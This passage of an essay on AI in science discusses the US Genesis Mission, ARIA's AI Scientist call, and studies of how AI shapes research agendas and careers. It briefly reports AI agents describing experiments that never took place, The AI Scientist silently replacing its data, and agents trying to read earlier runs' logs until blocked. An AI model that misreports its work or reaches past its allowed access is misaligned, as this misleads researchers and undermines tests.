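That month, 24 companies also signed initial agreements to collaborate. By July 2026, members of the mission's consortium had promised over $800 million, according to the American Institute of Physics. The department was putting over $250 million from its own budget into research awards. Some of the companies' share may come as services instead of cash. Google, for example, promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts the whole effort at $5 billion,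 with money from several agencies.

The order leaves the energy secretary to write policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from "AI-directed experiments". The secretary must also set rules for access to data and vet everyone who uses the platform. None of these tasks has a deadline. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the Department of Energy promises the winning teams agents, supercomputers and models from industry partners, but doesn't cover who will own what they discover. Ownership is a large question to leave open when the mission is meant to get companies and universities to pool their data.

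### The first year's awards

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams working on the challenges (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). More than 5,000 proposals came in, according to Nvidia, which has committed computing and expertise to the mission (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). In July, after a merit review, the department picked 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to apply AI to nuclear energy.

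Another 12 awards followed in October, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects, so fewer than 6% of the proposals succeeded.

Many of these projects build resources for AI and wouldn't count as AI research systems. A team at the University of California San Diego, for instance, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for use in training models. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory comes closer with a platform meant to design and run particle accelerators autonomously.

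It is too early to judge the results. The October announcement describes what the teams will build but gives no findings. The order required that the president receive a report on scientific advances within a year, but did not require that the report be published.

A test from outside the mission suggests that the department will need to check agents' work. Nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories, and none of their 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements. Of those papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents had described experiments that never took place. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, so they need confirming. The AI Scientist also misreported its work, sometimes replacing its data without saying so.

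### From the executive order to a fusion machine

One of the October awards went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that is building a demonstration fusion device called SPARC. It will make a digital twin of SPARC, which is a computer model of one particular machine that engineers can keep up to date with the machine's own measurements. Several people had made choices before the company could start:

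| Step | Who chose | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, November 2025 | The president | Nuclear fission and fusion as a priority area |
| List of challenges, February 2026 | The energy secretary and officials | Faster delivery of fusion energy, with digital twins as part of the method |
| Call for applications, March 2026 | Officials | The money on offer and the rules |
| Proposal | The company | A twin of its own device |
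| Award, October 2026 | Officials | This project and 11 others |
| The research itself | Scientists and engineers on the project | What to simulate, and what counts as an improvement |

The last row is partly a guess. The department describes the task in one sentence, as building a twin to "simulate and optimize operations" of the device. It doesn't say whether the best operation means more power, a longer run, less wear on the walls or something else. The team will presumably decide that and then give the AI system a score to improve, which leaves the system very little of the agenda to set.

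The company's choice of machine seems to me the most important one after the president's.

The officials warn against "isolated, device-specific trial-and-error approaches" and call for a platform that the whole fusion industry can use, yet this award pays for a model of one company's device. The two aims are compatible if the company shares its methods and data. The ownership terms, which the order left to be decided later, determine whether it must share them.

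### ARIA's call for AI scientists

The UK launched ARIA in 2023 to fund risky research. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025), which opened in October, offered up to £500,000 each for five or six projects of at most nine months. To qualify, a system had to form hypotheses, design experiments, get them run in a laboratory, interpret the results and write most of the report. People could do some of the laboratory work, and applicants could build on models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but the system had to be working already. Simulations alone weren't enough, so The AI Scientist, which experiments only on computers, would not have qualified.

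Applicants chose the research area and two problems within it. They had to be confident that their system could solve the first, called the base problem, but it might well fail at the second, the extension problem. ARIA suggested examples, such as finding a drug target for a disease in women's health, but also accepted problems outside its own areas of interest. People could set the initial direction if they disclosed it, but the system then had to propose and design the experiments. ARIA also accepted proposals that an AI system had written.

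The call drew 245 applications, more than any other ARIA call. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, the agency doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and funded 12 projects, about 5% of the applications. One project pairs Edison Scientific, the supplier of Kosmos, with a researcher at University College London to study why lysosomes, which break down a cell's waste, fail with age. Others concern cancer vaccines, microbial protein and a mobile robot scientist at the University of Liverpool.

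The contract deals with output selection better than most. ARIA pays for a fair report of the work even if the experiment fails, so a team has less reason to hide a failure. Teams must make clear in the report what people did and what the AI did, and ARIA's staff visit each team to verify that the system is doing the work. ARIA gets a permanent license to use the results within government for non-commercial purposes, but the public may see much less, because the call only gives ARIA the right to publish a summary without confidential information. Project APE, by contrast, publishes every paper.

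Projects that started in January 2026 as planned should have finished by the end of October. In late November, ARIA's updates page still listed no final reports.

### A client that runs its own tests

ARIA built a simple AI scientist to find out what such systems can do. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe how they placed it in five virtual worlds, each governed by about five invented rules. Since the rules differ from those on Earth, a model couldn't succeed by recalling textbook knowledge. One agent proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiments on simulated instruments, for up to 24 hours.

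GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in a world about cause and effect, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models would probably do better, since scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

The scores are somewhat generous. Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't subtract points for false rules. A model that found two, three and four rules in its three runs would score four, but a client who paid for one run should expect about three. The agents also tried to read the logs of earlier runs when they could, until the researchers blocked their access.

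These worlds are far simpler than a laboratory, but the exercise is worth copying because a public body that has tested the models itself is less easily impressed by a supplier's demonstration.

### A list or an open call

The two approaches are more alike than they seem, because in both, applicants designed the projects and officials picked the winners. The American list mainly restricts what people can apply for. A team that wanted to use AI to study endometriosis would find little on the list that fits, while ARIA gave women's health as an example.

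But ARIA gave the freedom to choose a problem only to the small group of people with a working AI research system and access to a laboratory. Several of them are suppliers, who benefit from picking a problem that makes their system look good. The base problem almost encourages this. The extension problem is a sensible counterweight, because it rewards applicants for naming something they may not manage. A patients' group could get its question into the call only by finding a team with a system to take it on.

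A government's list of research challenges is easier to dispute than ARIA's choice of applicants. Anyone can read the 26 challenges and object that solar power is missing, and voters can replace the government that wrote them. ARIA names its 12 winners, but outsiders can't see what the other 233 applicants wanted to study. Neither approach gave the public a say beforehand, which will bother anyone who thinks research priorities get their authority from public deliberation.

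### Work that no company would pick

The best argument for public direction is the radioactive waste cleanup on the American list. The Department of Energy has about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks, and expects the whole cleanup to cost $540 billion over eight decades. AI companies choose famous problems in mathematics partly for the publicity, and drug companies choose diseases with large markets, so neither has much reason to work on old waste tanks. The department does, and it also has more than 30 years of operating data that nobody else can supply.

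Governments can also pay for things that many researchers need but none would buy alone. *A New National Purpose* (Boakye, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, calls for the UK to fund shared computing, automated laboratories and large scientific datasets. It also calls for public grand challenges for scientific software, because academics get little credit for maintaining tools and often abandon them. Shared laboratories would affect the research agenda most, because their owner can decide which hypotheses from a system like Co-Scientist get tested.

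### Where the money comes from

Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, warn that research using AI is attracting money while other fields risk losing funding. They cite the Genesis Mission as a sign of government support for such work. They also worry that uneven access to AI will concentrate influence among the researchers who can afford it. The mission could improve access for the 142 universities in its first round of projects while leaving the rest further behind.

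Other research funding is under threat. One critic quoted by AIP pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science by 7% for 2026 and had terminated billions of dollars in grants. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should be one part of federal research and can't substitute for the work of other agencies.

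Gil has pushed back on reports that the office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In June, he told Axios that Congress needs to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). So Gil and the critics agree that science needs more money. Settling whether the mission has displaced other work would require comparing what the department funded in each field before and after the mission began. A proposed cut isn't enough evidence, because Congress can reject it.

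### Dependence on suppliers

The companies have promised contributions worth more than three times what the department is spending from its own budget on the research awards, but a credit for Google's cloud can only be spent with Google. A laboratory that builds its agents and data around one company's models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. The supplier may also learn which problems the national laboratories consider promising, the same worry that Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI raised among mathematicians.

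The department can limit this by spreading its work across several suppliers, and it has 24 initial agreements to choose from. It could also require teams to keep their data and instructions in a form that works with other models. But Gil has said that the laboratories have far less computing power than they could use, so the department can't bargain very hard.

Britain has fewer suppliers of its own. Boakye and colleagues calculate that without Google DeepMind, the UK's share of citations in the 100 leading AI papers would fall from 7.8% to 1.9%. An article in *The Times* about the Oxford cancer project, linked from ARIA's page, presents the project's "sovereign" laboratory as a way to develop vaccines without giving up patient data or discoveries to Silicon Valley. This aim is reasonable, and control over the data is probably the most valuable part of it. But ARIA let applicants build on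 American language models, so a British system may still stop working properly when an American company retires the model it depends on.

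## Effects on what scientists study and how they are rewarded

Most scientists who use AI have no government award and no complete AI research system, and instead use chatbots, coding agents and specialized models for one task at a time. Aiken and colleagues cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools for their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Nobody coordinates them, but if the tools push many of them in the same direction, a field's agenda can shift without anyone deciding that it should.

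### Topics with plenty of data

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as having used AI in the research.

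To compare the range of topics, the researchers used embeddings, in which similar papers lie close together. They then took a batch of papers, found its center c, and measured the distance from there to the most remote paper:

c = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and n is the number of papers in the batch. Positions have 768 coordinates, but this example uses one. Five papers at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 have their center at 3, and the farthest paper is 6 away, so the knowledge extent is 6. If the last paper were at 4, the center would be 2 and the extent only 2. A single unusual paper can change the extent a lot, so it helps that the researchers drew 1,000 samples in each field.

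The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the gap appeared in all six fields. The AI papers also clustered more around particular problems. The availability of data seems to be the main reason. Topics with plenty of data attracted more AI work, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that research will move away from questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce.

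Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. These associations give individual scientists a good career reason to use AI, even if the field as a whole would be better off with more variety.

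The study doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so they could cover similar topics while other research stayed as varied as before. The study also doesn't fully establish cause and effect, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Scientists who adopted AI published more and were cited more than others with similar early careers, but they may still have been more ambitious or had richer laboratories. Most of the data also concern older tools, such as programs that classify images. The pattern looks similar in the first years of large language models, but that part of the analysis is preliminary.

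### What newer models suggest

Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. (Evans also worked on the *Nature* study, so the two are not entirely independent.) The study invited scientists who had written a total of 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and 6,749 took part. Models that answer without first reasoning produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones, so narrowness may be partly a weakness of older models. But without being prompted, no model proposed that something has no effect, which people do more readily.

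The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Even a model that suggests a wide range of ideas could therefore narrow a field if people take up only the most familiar ones.

Evans also analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, claims of no effect fell sharply and the range of ideas shrank. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT causing these changes, but the pandemic also disrupted research in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the two.

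There is much less evidence on agents that choose their own questions. Tang and Yang found that these systems' ideas varied less than people's, but they mostly tested small models. Project APE's papers got higher ratings on topics with more support in the literature, though this is better evidence of where agents do well than of which topics they pick.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and had the AI refine or evaluate it. Most AI research systems work in nearly the opposite way, with a person setting the area and the system finding the question. A chatbot that suggests directions could influence an agenda more than such a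 system, because a direction affects every question that follows. If thousands of people in one field ask the same model where to look, many may get similar answers. The study's abstract doesn't report how often the scientists followed the AI's advice.

Only the companies that supply the models have records like these. Liao and Shan work for OpenAI, and Chatterji is affiliated with both OpenAI and Duke University. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with its own model. Outsiders who want to know whether a popular model is steering a field therefore depend on the model's supplier to admit it.

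*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a smaller study, asked climate scientists whether an AI assistant's first draft had anchored their thinking. Thirty-one percent agreed, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. These percentages fit a group of 13 people, with four agreeing, three disagreeing and six neutral. The scientists added most of the final report's content themselves, which suggests that a first draft need not determine what a report covers.

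### More papers and more checking

Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), link signs of AI-assisted writing to 36% to 60% more preprints per author, depending on the preprint server. The true effect could be smaller if researchers tend to start using AI when they already have more to write up. Because the study detects AI use from wording, it also misses anyone who uses AI only for analysis.

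The time saved on writing doesn't all become research time. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech produced the report, and most of its authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

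These are the scientists' own estimates. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Such people probably save more time than average, but they may also be better at checking, so it is hard to say whether the checking figure is too high or too low.

About 44% of the respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Co-Scientist's users faced the same problem when they had to pick a few drugs from a long list. Codreanu and colleagues also report "a tilt toward safer questions", which fits the worry about narrowing. If AI makes only ideas and analysis cheaper, a risky experiment still costs as much as before, and more experiments compete for the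 same laboratory. That could explain the tilt, which is otherwise surprising because cheaper research should reduce the cost of a failed idea.

Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrows a comparison with a highway, where extra lanes are no use if a tollbooth causes the delay. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) proposes, in effect, to relieve the bottleneck by adding capacity for experiments. Governments would pay for more experimental facilities and rent out bench space or machine time to researchers with computational predictions to test. They would also build automated laboratories that many institutions could share, as visiting scientists already share equipment at US national laboratories. Google DeepMind has a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and gives independent scientists money and access to Co-Scientist so they can test its hypotheses.

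The proposal is good because more laboratory capacity would help scientists whether or not their hypotheses came from AI. But it would also make Google's products more valuable at public expense, so a public laboratory should choose which hypotheses to test without favoring those from a particular supplier's system. Otherwise, other ideas could wait longer to be tested as Google funds tests of Co-Scientist's ideas and governments build laboratories for them.

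### Careers built on paper counts

Universities and funders have long treated the number of papers a researcher produces as a sign of effort and ability. This measure was already poor, and it gets worse when papers cost little to produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a conference submission written entirely by machine costs about two dollars. Reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on journal papers in 2020, before such submissions began. An author who submits ten papers instead of one gets most of the benefit, while reviewers do most of the extra work.

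Judging scientists by their number of papers also affects which questions they study. Someone who needs five papers this year will prefer questions that an agent can answer from existing data to questions that need three years of fieldwork. In Schimank's terms, careers and reputation restrict the choice, even if no funder forbids the fieldwork.

Journals require authors to be people who answer for the work, so an AI system can't be one. The rule makes sense, because a model can't answer a complaint or lose a job. But it gives all the credit for an agent's work to the people who ran it, even if they contributed only a prompt. Readers then depend on those people to disclose what the AI did.

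Gusev and Bernal Neira describe thirteen experiments in which people who admitted using AI earned less trust than people who said nothing. In another experiment, only about a fifth of those who wrote with a model mentioned it. An author who discloses using AI can therefore come off worse than one who used it and said nothing, even if their papers are equally good.

Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that nobody can enforce rules on AI use. Authors can remove a watermark by rewording the text, and a theorem can't be watermarked because it has no wording to mark. Software that detects machine writing wrongly flags people who write in a second language more often than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira would stop using publication counts for hiring, promotion and grants, and would judge each result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how it was checked.

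They are probably right about theorems, which anyone can copy out by hand. An empirical study leaves more evidence of how it was done, and a journal can at least refuse one that comes without code and logs. Their alternative to counting is also hard to put into practice, because judging whether a result is new and useful takes expert time, which has become scarce. A committee with 200 applicants will be tempted to count something else, such as citations, which the *Nature* study also associates with AI use.

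A cheaper fix is to review less work per person. A committee could ask each applicant for their three best papers and ignore the rest, though this still favors applicants with many papers to choose from. Funders can also interview applicants, and Google DeepMind notes that the UK's Medical Research Council has gone back to doing so for those on its shortlist. It warns, however, that such methods can raise costs or favor established scientists.

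### Two researchers, two budgets

Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what happens when two equally able researchers have unequal computing budgets. Suppose an agent run costs $500, and one run in four yields a publishable result. Each researcher has 15 weeks a year for checking, and a proper check takes three weeks.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Runs | 4 | 40 |
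| Publishable results | 1 | 10 |
| Results there is time to check | 1 | 5 |

B publishes five papers to A's one if B checks everything, and ten if B skips the checks. A committee that counts papers will prefer B either way, and more strongly if B skips the checks.

Reading the papers doesn't fully solve this. B can publish the best five of ten results, while A has to publish the only one, so B's papers will probably be better on average too. The committee would be mistaking the effect of this selection for talent, and if it then gave B the next grant, the gap would grow.

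The numbers are invented, and falling prices will let both A and B do more each year. The example assumes the two researchers are equally able, but the gap in runs matters less the more good judgment can make up for it. In a field where most runs fail because the question was bad, a researcher who chooses good questions could beat one with ten times the money.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ask whether institutions should share computing the way they share libraries, instead of leaving it to each person's budget. This would help A, but whoever decided how many runs each person gets would gain some control over the agenda. Committees could also ask applicants how much they spent and how many runs they made. This would be easy to require, and would let committees see that B's five papers came from forty attempts.

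### Who answers for a mistake

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarizes an essay in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report that warns of a "responsibility gap". If scientists rely heavily on AI, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible when errors, biased outputs or invented information cause harm, especially in medicine.

Suppose a city abolishes its cheap bus fares because of a study in which an AI agent used ticket records from the wrong year. The supplier's contract requires clients to verify all results. The official who approved the report had read only the summary, and the outside reviewer never received the data. The supplier, the official and the reviewer can each blame someone else, and the agent can't be held to account.

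Authorship rules formally close this gap, because someone has signed for the work. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, likewise argues that delegating a task doesn't remove a scientist's responsibility for how the work gets done. A scientist who hands over an analysis still needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. But Gusev and Bernal Neira object that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". A signature lets the public know whom to blame, which may make the signer more careful, but it doesn't give the signer the time or expertise to check the claim.

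The essay suggests that institutions may need specialists who validate AI output. They would help with individual high-stakes studies, but would soon have a backlog like the one at Purdue. The essay also suggests strict limits on automating some decisions, such as funding awards and approvals for publication. Those limits matter more for the research agenda than the specialists do, because a system that chose which grants to fund would influence far more questions than one that worked on a single study.

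### Where experienced scientists come from

Sakana AI expects scientists to "move up the food chain" as AI takes over the routine work, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. But scientists have usually moved up by doing that routine work first. A doctoral student eventually learns to recognize wrong answers by cleaning data and repeating old analyses under an experienced researcher.

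A group leader with a fixed budget may now get more papers from agents than from a student. If every group chooses agents over students, the field will run short of experienced scientists a generation later. This is a forecast, but some measurements are consistent with it. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. This is 31% fewer, whereas the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. Most of the teams using AI had older tools, though, and the total number of junior scientists need not fall if there are more teams.

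Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a November 2025 study of American workers in the jobs most exposed to language models. It found that employment fell by about 16% in relative terms among those aged 22 to 25, while it grew by more than 8% among those aged 35 to 49. The study is observational and doesn't cover research, where grants and degree programs create many of the junior positions, so it is only a rough guide to what may happen to junior researchers.

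AI could also weaken the training of those who do get a place. In an education experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, students with free access to a model did better on their exercises but worse once they lost it. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users did no better afterwards than students who had never had a model. Google DeepMind suggests periods of training without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Universities could start this now at little cost. But a student who spends a year without agents will publish less than one who uses them, so employers would have to allow for this when hiring.

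### The case that cheap research widens the agenda

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain used more coal as steam engines became more efficient in the nineteenth century, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. Gusev and Bernal Neira raise the possibility that research will follow the same pattern. They suggest that if a study costs a few hundred dollars, many more questions become worth asking, and people may have to choose among them and put the answers to use.

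No university department would spend a year on the bus study, for example, to find out whether one city's fare cut helped disabled passengers. A local disability group could pay for an agent to do it, and would for the first time be a client with its own research agenda. But as with APE, missing data could prevent an answer, since ticket records probably don't show who is disabled.

Google DeepMind argues that agents could let small teams pursue ambitious ideas and help scientists work outside their own field, which might benefit smaller and poorer countries most. For example, the many scientists who can't program well can now describe the software they need in ordinary language. There are early signs of such a change. The share of single-author papers had long been falling, but since late 2022 the decline has stopped and partly reversed, according to research that Gusev and Bernal Neira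 cite. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also said that AI gave them more insights from other fields.

Neither sign shows that people are asking more varied questions. Someone writing alone can still choose the same popular topic as everyone else, and an insight from another field may improve only the method. The optimistic case and the narrowing could both be real if AI brings new people into research but leads them to the same large datasets.

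Liao and colleagues report that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Even if they are right about the pace, the range of questions scientists study might not grow.

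A funder could test whether AI agents change what scientists study by giving agents and computing time to half of a large group of applicants, chosen by lottery, and comparing the two halves' research topics over the next few years. The lottery would remove the main weakness of the *Nature* study, because ambition and money would no longer determine who used AI. The trial would need to include applicants whose fields have little data, since they are the most likely to change their questions to suit the tools.
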